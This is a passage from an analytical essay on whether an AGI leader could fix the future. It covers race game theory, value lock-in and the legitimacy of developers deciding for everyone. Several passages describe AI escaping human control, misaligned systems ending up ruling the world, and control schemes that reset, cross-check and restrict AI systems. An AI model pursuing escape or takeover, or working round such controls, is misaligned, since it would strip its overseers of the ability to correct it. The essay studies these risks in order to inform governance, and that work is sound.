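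### What could stop the leader

Wu points out that some rivals may be working in secret, and a leader can't stop rivals it doesn't know about. Rivals also have an easier task, because finding a way to resist usually takes less time than finding a way to rule.

Rivals may also be close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), accept that very advanced AI could plausibly overwhelm opponents who had only today's systems, but it might not overwhelm opponents whose AI was slightly less advanced. Rivals could stay that close through theft. On a five-level scale of security, only the top level can stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state, and by most accounts AI companies are at level two or three. Rival states could also sabotage the leader by corrupting its training runs or attacking its data centres.

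Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). If he is right, the leader in AI could grow far richer than its nuclear-armed rivals and still be unable to dictate to them.

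Even if somebody gains dominance, it may not be the developer. MacAskill expects one country or a coalition of allies to pull ahead, and a government could take over a private company's project long before that. A state that won through superintelligence would put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but Rendall and colleagues argue that the AI might take that place instead if it escaped human control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then a race towards it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. A developer who claims that its system could defeat every army on Earth can't also assume that the system would be easy to control.

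### Keeping it

Powerful rulers in the past had to rely on subordinates with their own aims, and eventually on successors. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove both problems. They think AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, which is a weaker assumption than superintelligence.

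Such an institution would first have to preserve its values without error. Written texts preserve values badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new moral dilemma. A stored AI mind, or a digital copy of a human one, could answer such questions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

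Digital copies need not decay as manuscripts do. Suppose that each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of getting a certain digit wrong, and that the errors are independent. If a computer keeps three copies and takes the majority, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. Finnveden and colleagues note that computers can protect calculations in a similar way with modest extra computation, since a computation of *w* steps needs only about *w* log *w* steps with error correction. But the errors have to be independent, and a meteor that hits a building damages every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any that are lost.

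Next, the institution would need AI systems that faithfully carried out the stored values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level systems would be enough. They would not have to perform as well as unaligned rivals, because a dominant institution could ban the rivals and test its own systems for as long as it liked. The systems' values could also differ slightly from the founders' values, as long as they were closer to them than the values of later human generations would be.

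These concessions help only a developer that already dominates the world and still controls its AI. During a race, a developer has neither the time to test slowly nor the power to ban anything. It could also lose all control to AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world.

An AI that starts out aligned might drift as it learns. People's values change with age, social pressure and new arguments, and an AI's might too if its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution regularly reset its systems to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies, brief each one differently and check whether they agreed. If a line of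 argument kept changing the systems' views, the institution could refuse to let them consider it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress, which would be grim but possible.

### The old causes of instability

States have nevertheless always changed or fallen eventually. Finnveden and colleagues list four past causes and explain how each might disappear.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the economist Bryan Caplan argues that seeing richer and happier countries weakened Soviet party members' faith in their own system. A world government or an unchallenged global power would, almost by definition, face no foreign threats, so the main question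 is whether anyone could gain such a position.

When leaders age and die, new ones with different views replace them. An AI does not age, and it could survive accidents and assassins by having copies in many places. Medicine might also stop human ageing, but this might not keep human rulers in power much longer. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished when Finnveden and colleagues cited it, indicated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because something else usually removes dictators first. Caplan, however, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

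Technological and social change can favour people with new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at "technological maturity", the point at which people have invented every major technology possible. For the period before then, Finnveden and colleagues again base their argument on dominance. They think that if one coalition is strong enough, no invention would give a previously powerless group enough of an advantage to overthrow it.

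Rebellion usually needs help from inside the regime, or at least soldiers who stand aside. A government whose army, police and power stations all ran on loyal AI would not depend on anyone's cooperation, and it could also watch everybody else. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that in 2022 about $10 an hour would rent computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, assigning one AI to watch one person around the clock would cost nearly $90,000 a year, so the scheme depends on computing becoming much cheaper. In the past, computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. They think an institution could probably manage with far less surveillance, perhaps only enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or rival powers, or from leaving to settle space. They worry most about hacking here, because a flaw that would cause limited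 damage in a divided world might spread everywhere in a centralised one.

Natural disasters seem less of a threat. The dust from an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption kills mainly by blocking sunlight, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

### Feasible does not mean likely

Finnveden and colleagues repeatedly say that their argument is about what is feasible, not what is likely. They think the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption are solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep to their goals. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

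Those are judgements about whether someone could succeed under favourable conditions. The chance that a first developer actually fixes the future is a product of several probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(fixes the future) = P(gains dominance) × P(controls its AI) × P(wants to fix the future) × P(succeeds)

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about the last of these. Even if that were certain, the product could be small. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody might want an institution that its founders could never change, and that most people might eventually reach similar ideas about what is good. A developer might also be unable to keep its own side united. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* questions whether even a state that had won the race could remain internally stable.

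### MacAskill on lasting effects

MacAskill does argue about likelihood. He is answering the common objection that the effects of anything people do now, short of causing human extinction, will eventually wash out. He looks for what he calls "persistent path-dependence". This is path dependence whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how valuable the future is. Six kinds of event might have such effects:

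- the creation of institutions enforced by AGI
- the concentration of most of the world's power in a few hands
- large-scale settlement beyond the Earth
- the arrival of people or AIs that need never die
- the mass creation of new minds whose makers choose what they will want
- the ability of people to rewrite their own beliefs and desires

Several of these would not require anyone to conquer the world. Countries could set up AGI to enforce a treaty between them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely, and the rule for dividing them would then matter for as long as civilisation lasted. A developer whose technology made early settlement possible could therefore cause a permanent outcome it neither chose nor foresaw.

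Power also need not be permanent from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can guarantee its rule for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. This process, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity", makes permanent rule easier to reach because the government's founders don't have to solve every problem in advance, but one failed extension would end the process. Lasting influence might even have begun long before AI. He suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its constitutional values into institutions run by AGI, its eighteenth-century founders will have helped to steer the far future.

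MacAskill is not confident that any of these events will happen, though he thinks them fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. He expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly through things other than extinction or a takeover by AI. That is a large reduction for one century, but two-thirds of the variance would remain. The estimate is his own judgement and not the result of a model. It covers everything that happens this century, so the part that depends on who develops AI first must be smaller.

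### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson had already criticised an earlier version of this case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The book argued that some organisation might use AGI to take over the world and freeze its values. Hanson replied that immortality gives nobody the power to take over, since many immortal beings could go on competing, and that it doesn't keep values stable either. Firms, cities and nations can in principle live for ever, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". Of the scenarios MacAskill had offered, Hanson thought only Bostrom's very rapid takeoff came close to producing permanent rule, and he considers it unlikely. He added that any power ruling the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

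The point about aliens is mainly an objection to the word "forever", since Finnveden and colleagues think a lock-in of a few million years is long enough to matter. Their proposals for resetting and supervising AI systems partly answer the point about values. A firm changes partly because its staff do, and it can't restore its founders from a backup as it could an AI system. But an institution that keeps discarding what its systems have learned, or forbids them to think about certain questions, would probably fall behind competitors that did neither. It could safely do so only if it had no serious competitors, and Hanson doubts that anyone could take over in the first place.

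Hanson was more worried about the remedy MacAskill's book recommended, a "long reflection" of perhaps many centuries in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would work out what it valued before doing anything irreversible. The book also favoured international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson thought any authority strong enough to protect such a reflection and hold back competition for that long could itself freeze values in place, and that MacAskill had not considered this danger.

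## The view that competition among rivals decides

Hanson doubted that any developer could escape competition for long enough to determine the future. People who hold the competitive view go further, and doubt that a developer in a close race can even choose how carefully to build. A company might want another year to test a system, but if its rivals release theirs in the meantime, the delay may do little except give them the lead. Writers on AI call this pressure to give up caution for speed "race dynamics". On this view, any leader would feel the same pressure, so who is ahead matters much less than how many rivals there are, how close behind they are and what they would lose by coming second.

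### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model that several later papers build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is

score = c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

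Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. It has no reason to overtake as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety level at the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the lead rises to 0.5, its safety is 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

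The follower's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, whatever the leader's own intentions. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can't help by setting an example. Suppose it starts at total safety. The follower can win by going just below 0.8, and the leader can win the race back by giving up a little safety. They keep undercutting each other until they reach a Nash equilibrium, with the leader at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2, where neither gains by going further. A leader that could bind itself to total safety would lose, but the follower's AI would then work with a probability of almost 0.8, twice as high as the race produces. Such a commitment is hard to keep because the leader could win by breaking it.

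Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. For μ = 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 60% |
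| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, because a team that sees a rival just behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. Public knowledge can be safer, however, when enmity is low and skill matters little relative to risk-taking. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

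The model leaves out war, so its results don't make secrecy a good policy. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two states might go to war because each expected to win.

In the model, a disaster is also equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the risk falls only on developers who skip safety procedures. This fits the case of a self-driving car company ruined by its cars' crashes better than the case of a system that escapes human control. A developer that would suffer all the harm from a failure has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

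### When caution pays

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't usually compete by cutting safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who worked at OpenAI at the time, suggest this is because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They think these pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

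A company deciding whether to develop AI responsibly therefore has to guess what its rival will do. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, it is rational for the company to be careful when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Suppose a company's payoff is *a* = 3 if both it and its rival are careful, *b* = 0 if only the company is, *c* = 2 if only the rival is, and *d* = 1 if neither is. Being careful is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. If *c* were 4, being careful would never be the better choice, however much the company trusted its rival. So trust helps only if exploiting a careful rival isn't too profitable. Outsiders can change the payoffs instead. Customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*, while fines and lawsuits lower *c* and *d*.

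An industry can also regulate itself. Askell and colleagues compare the inspection body of the American nuclear power industry with a less successful programme in the chemical industry. They suggest the nuclear body may do better because it works with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

Askell and colleagues also warn that first-mover advantages may not exist in AI, so they present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn from its experience with customers and wait until the rules are clear. Some writers on other industries have argued that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. A race may also have no finish line. If companies are competing only to stay ahead, they deal with each other repeatedly, and each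 can reward a careful rival or retaliate against a careless one, though close rivals would still have reason to hurry.

The paper mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, though it calls this assumption implausible. It uses the assumption to examine a bad case, and warns that describing companies this way may help make it true. Employees who care about the consequences won't eliminate the pressure to hurry, but they will put up some resistance to it.

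### The case for racing

Some people who accept that races are dangerous still think a careful developer should try to win, because if it steps back, the race will continue and someone less careful or less benevolent will come first. The formula for two teams gives this view some support. At enmity of 0.5, a leader whose lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 goes from total safety to a 60 per cent chance of disaster, so a developer that wants to be careful near the end may have to hurry at the beginning. According to *Against racing to AGI*, both Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones.

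The same paper sets out the case for a state to race. That case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is already racing or will. Delay would also postpone cures and economic growth, and it may not make AI much safer, because alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and may eventually need those systems' help with the research.

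Suppose that two states each get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and that a state that races alone gets 4 while its rival gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It concerns only self-interest. The claim that a worse actor would otherwise win also depends on the moral premise that one of the two would use its victory much better than the other.

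*Against racing to AGI* replies that winning would leave many of the dangers in place. A perfectly aligned system could still be misused, or frighten a rival into starting a war. People might also gradually hand over power to such systems because anyone who refused would fall behind. Laws, treaties and institutions could reduce these dangers, but they take time to develop, and racing leaves less of it. Racing also undermines safety research. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and a developer that would lose the race by stopping has little use for the results. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

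For these reasons, the paper lowers the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, on the grounds that the winner is unlikely to really dominate. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a weak sense, because racing is still never worse than restraint and is sometimes better. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

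Their case for restraint therefore also depends on restraint making a rival less likely to race. Suppose that the rival holds back 80 per cent of the time if a state shows restraint but only 30 per cent of the time if it races. On the revised payoffs, restraint is worth 2.4 on average and racing 1.6. If the figures are 60 and 50 per cent, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 2. The better choice therefore depends on how much one state's restraint influences the other. The authors decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they don't think any rival is. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading companies and countries. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warned the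 United States against provoking the race it feared. They may be right, but a state's intentions are hard to judge from outside and can change quickly.

A state that fears its rival could also threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed making this a standing system of deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". *Against racing to AGI* argues that this might buy time, but that better algorithms and chips would gradually reduce the importance of the large data centres that states could attack, and that a mistaken strike on one could start a nuclear war. The paper favours international agreements with inspections and penalties, though it does not estimate how likely states are to reach them.

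### When a moratorium would hold

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two self-interested states would both keep to a pause on superintelligence. In their model, a state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing. If someone builds a system that nobody can control, both states get −*C*, so *C* = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The more capable state almost always wins when technological uncertainty, σ, is small, but the result gets closer to a coin toss as σ grows.

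Each state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races at a safety level *s* of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The moratorium is stable if neither state would gain by breaking it alone. The weaker state is the harder one to satisfy, and it will keep to the pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P − 1

where *P* is the stronger state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For evenly matched states (*P* = 0.5) with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, *C* has to be at least about 1.6. Doubling σ lowers the threshold to about 0.8, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances. Lowering *W* to 0.7 has nearly the same effect. A large gap between the states raises it, to as much as 4.2 in the first case, because racing multiplies a small chance of winning by more than it does a large one.

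States may never begin a joint pause, even if it would be stable once begun. In the first case, if *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, a joint race is also stable. Each state would prefer a joint pause but won't risk pausing alone, so diplomacy and inspections could determine whether they pause or race. If *C* is above about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced.

The model may overstate the benefits of a moratorium. In the model, a pause removes all the danger and one of the two states then wins safely, whereas a real pause might collapse or end with the safety problem unsolved. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in its equations somebody always builds it. It also argues that the value governments and the public assign to *C* is rising, mainly on the evidence of open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments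 founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not how much supremacy a government would give up. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

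*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. If the winner gains a sizeable advantage and everybody shares the catastrophe, players race however large the catastrophe is. For example, if disaster is equally likely whichever state builds the system first, a state that pauses is as likely to suffer it as one that races, so only the prize affects the decision. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses and still wins avoids the disaster for certain, so the size of the disaster, *C*, still affects the decision. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether a state makes itself safer by being cautious.

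### How much speed rivalry adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to quantify a race between companies. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time, but a company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

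| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

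Gan explains the difference by asking when another month of delay is worth accepting. Under a common rule, the industry accepts it if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing company wants a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is the value of a head start in winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth. With three companies, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Part of the difference arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Most of it comes from the prize, which a company can win from its rivals although the industry as a whole gains nothing when everyone speeds up.

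The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The prize accounts for about 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes the prize first, but only 39 per cent if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds. The common rule is close to a halt, and companies that had to earn money from each new system might never agree to it.

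The model's comparisons between scenarios are more useful than its absolute levels of risk. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow partway, and the industry gets part of the benefit. This supports the claim that the structure of a race matters more than the intentions of any one developer. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In the model, raising the share of computing power that each company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent. The risk would fall further if the companies did not respond by speeding up. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, the risk is about 4 per cent.

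If every company released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and this would work as well as a common rule. Extra information made matters worse in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in that model learned only how close their rivals were, not how to match them. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what they release.

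### If the winner does not take all

The size of the danger in these models depends heavily on the value of coming second. In the race between two teams, a leader ahead by 0.2 can choose total safety if enmity is 0.2 or less, meaning that the loser values the outcome at least 80 per cent as much as winning. In the first case from the moratorium model, evenly matched states can keep to a pause even when *C* is zero, provided *W* is below about 0.39. The finding that players race no matter how large the catastrophe also holds only if the winner's prize is sizeable.

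Gan does not assume that the winner takes all. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize only 55 per cent of the time, and the race is still very fast. Halving the value of a head start reduces the risk from 75 to 49 per cent. With no prize for speed, the risk is still 12 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under a common rule, because each company ignores the danger it creates for the others. That problem, and the harm to outsiders that Askell and colleagues describe, would exist even in an industry with no first-mover advantage.

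The case for racing depends more than any of these results on the assumption that the winner could dominate. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that if AI gives nobody that power, losing is much less frightening, because the loser may catch up and other countries can resist the winner together. Measured gaps between developers are some evidence of whether the loser is likely to catch up. But anyone who argues that a country must win because second place would be ruinous has to accept that its rivals may think the same, which would give them a strong reason to cut corners.

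## The objection that no developer should set the future

Even if a careful developer won the race, its system worked as intended and nobody died, the developer would still be deciding how everybody else lives. Some critics think that no developer has the right to do this, however capable or kind it is.

Critics object that a developer exposes people to risks they never accepted and doesn't represent them. They also argue that it holds public power privately, without having to answer for how it uses that power, that it has blind spots even when it means well, and that it binds later generations who had no part in the choice. Answering one of these objections may not answer another. For example, a developer could make its system perfectly safe without representing anyone, and an elected government could still have blind spots.

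### Risks that other people did not accept

The original poster in the forum debate about AGI and aggression compared developers to gamblers, who may stake their own lives on a bet that could make them rich, but not other people's. A developer might answer that everyone would share the winnings. The poster, who wears glasses, replied with a story in which a stranger drags them into an alley, anaesthetises them and performs laser eye surgery. Even if the operation went perfectly, the stranger would have done wrong by taking away the patient's choice.

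The poster allowed that a small enough risk and a large enough benefit might outweigh this wrong. Some allowance like this is necessary, because almost everything people do puts strangers at some risk. Drivers don't ask each pedestrian for permission, but people accept driving because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, legislatures set the rules and insurers pay the victims. A developer whose system might kill everyone can't offer compensation for that outcome, because there would be no survivors to receive it.

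One commenter replied that the same objection would apply to industrialisation, which nobody put to a vote, and to every other technology that changed the world. The commenter wrote that industrialisation was perhaps an act of aggression in some sense, but that acting on that thought might well have done more harm than good. The commenter preferred a society where people are free to build and sell technologies as long as they obey the law.

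This is a good answer to anyone who demands unanimous consent, and the poster agreed that the world can't hold a referendum on every invention. But people had time to respond to industrialisation. It took generations to spread, and those it hurt could form unions and press for new laws. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, about sixty years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford. If superintelligence arrived within a few years and its effects were permanent, people wouldn't have that long to respond. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the comparison is much stronger. The commenter thought the disagreement was probably about how suddenly AI would improve, which seems right.

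The comparison also treats progress as something people can only accept or refuse. *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* (2024), by the innovation scholar Andy Stirling, argues that innovation has a direction as well as a speed, and that talk of a race along a fixed track hides the choice of direction. The poster favoured a different direction, towards specialised tools such as programs that predict how proteins fold, with people deciding how to use them. Another commenter doubted that specialised tools could replace general ones, because a good translator or virtual doctor has to understand people.

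A harder reply to answer is that not building AGI is also a choice imposed on others. Several commenters pointed out that people are dying now of diseases that a very capable system might cure. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If we make the very generous assumption that AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and count only people alive today, a year's delay would be justified only if it lowered the chance of AGI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For a ten-year delay, the threshold would be about 7.5 points. These thresholds would be lower if AGI prevented only some deaths, or if we also counted the people who could never be born after an extinction.

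The commenter who defended industrialisation drew a similar distinction, arguing that small improvements in governance could easily justify a six-month delay, but only the prospect of catastrophic or irreversible harm could justify a ten-year one. People who recommend waiting therefore owe an explanation to those who will die in the meantime. But this does not mean a company should decide. A dying patient might reasonably accept a much larger risk than a healthy twenty-year-old would, and a company that expects to profit is badly placed to judge between them.

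### How few people might decide

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier worked out how a short lead might bring dominance, told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that, without international coordination, he expects one to five companies to own the giant networks of data centres. He expects each company to run perhaps a million copies of its one to three smartest systems. Copies of the same system share the same values, so if the systems are superintelligent, about ten minds will direct the robot armies and influence what people read on their phones. Nobody chooses those minds' values at present, because nobody knows how to specify them. If researchers solved that problem, Kokotajlo thinks the companies' chief executives would choose the values, or at any rate between one and a hundred people would.

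A hundred people would be about one in 80 million of the world's people. A parliament of a few hundred can legitimately govern a large country, but voters choose it and can replace it. Almost everyone affected by an AI company has no say in who runs it, though its investors and customers have some influence, mostly in proportion to their money.

The poster imagined a developer about to release an aligned AGI. The developer must first explain the plan to every person on Earth, one at a time, and hand each of them a gun. Shooting the developer is the only way to stop the plan, and carries no penalty. The poster guessed that the developer would be dead before meeting the hundredth person.

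That may be right, but it is a very demanding test. If each visitor had only a 1 per cent chance of shooting, the developer would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred visitors and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand. A plan to vaccinate every child or abolish slavery would also have failed it. The story shows how strongly some people might object, including people who would find a world without work or death repugnant, but it doesn't show that a plan needs everyone's approval to be legitimate.

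The most hopeful reply to the worry about representation came from a commenter who argued that markets would offer many systems with different values. If Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, someone else could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and people would buy that. The commenter thought that making sure somebody builds the good product is more reliable than trying to stop everyone from building the bad one.

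Ordinary software often works like this. For AGI, the argument holds only if several developers stay roughly level, which depends on how long leads last. The buyers must also be the people affected, but someone in a poor country might never buy a system and still lose a job to one. Markets are better at letting people choose an assistant than at settling questions that have a single answer for everybody, such as whether to automate an army. A seller also has to decide whether to serve customers who want to hurt others. Their victims haven't consented to that, but a seller that refuses is again choosing which uses to allow.

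### Private owners with public power

Hilgartner (2009), in *Intellectual Property and the Politics of Emerging Technology*, argues that a patent can give its owner "configuration power", the ability to influence how a technology fits into people's lives, in addition to the market power that lets the owner profit from an invention. He argues that the usual way of thinking about patents misses configuration power.

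His main example is genetic testing for breast cancer. In the mid-1990s, American providers tested for mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 in different ways. OncorMed tested only women it considered at high risk, while Myriad Genetics tested any sample a doctor sent in and advertised directly to the public. Doctors, scientists and patients' groups argued over who should be tested, whether counselling should come with the result and how to explain uncertain findings. These questions mattered because a woman who misunderstood her result might have her breasts removed unnecessarily, or feel so reassured that she stopped going for mammograms. After a patent dispute, the two companies reached a settlement that left Myriad with exclusive rights to the tests in the United States, and Myriad then eliminated the alternatives.

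Patients could not vote on any of this. The patent system required Myriad to publish its invention but let the company decide in private how to use it. Hilgartner adds that the public often can't see which alternatives an owner has rejected. In this case people could, because several versions were already on sale and activists were paying attention.

AI companies depend more on secrecy than on patents. Secrecy hides decisions just as well, but it leaves rivals free to develop the same technology independently and offer it on other terms. That freedom matters little if only a few companies can afford the computing power.

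Defenders of the patent system reply that the patent office rewards invention and leaves these choices to regulators, courts and customers. Such checks did limit Myriad's power. Other countries organised the tests differently, sometimes against the company's wishes, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent naturally occurring DNA. But that ruling came about seventeen years after the tests went on the market. Correction of this kind takes time, and a developer with enough power might prevent it altogether.

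Hilgartner would keep patents, and he sees no need for special scrutiny of ordinary ones. For unusually important ones, he suggests separating the royalties from control over how the invention is used. For example, a legal body could own the patent on a disease gene, pay royalties to the inventor, and let a board vote on how to use the gene. The board's members would have legal duties to citizens, patients' groups, doctors and scientists. He admits that critics like him have been better at finding fault than at designing alternatives, partly because existing law makes such bodies hard to try out. A similar board for an AI company would also need the power to see what the company was doing, and its members would have to be chosen by a process the company did not control.

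### Good intentions and blind spots

In a related online discussion, one participant was willing to trust the researchers, arguing that people bright and conscientious enough to lead the work at a big AI company tend to be good. The participant added that once the technical problems were solved, doing right by everyone would not take unusual virtue. Others answered that politicians and executives would have more control than researchers, as they had over the hydrogen bomb.

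Even good people in charge could make mistakes they couldn't see. The poster in the aggression debate gave the example of a sincere developer who wants everyone to be as free as possible but writes rules with gaps that nobody on the team notices. Many people also reject the goal of making everyone equally free to live as they like. The poster shared that goal but was still disturbed by the idea of permanently imposing any system on everyone.

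In a February 2026 conversation with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the moral philosopher William MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. If he doesn't know, a software company probably doesn't either. They also discussed the resulting danger that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone has noticed them.

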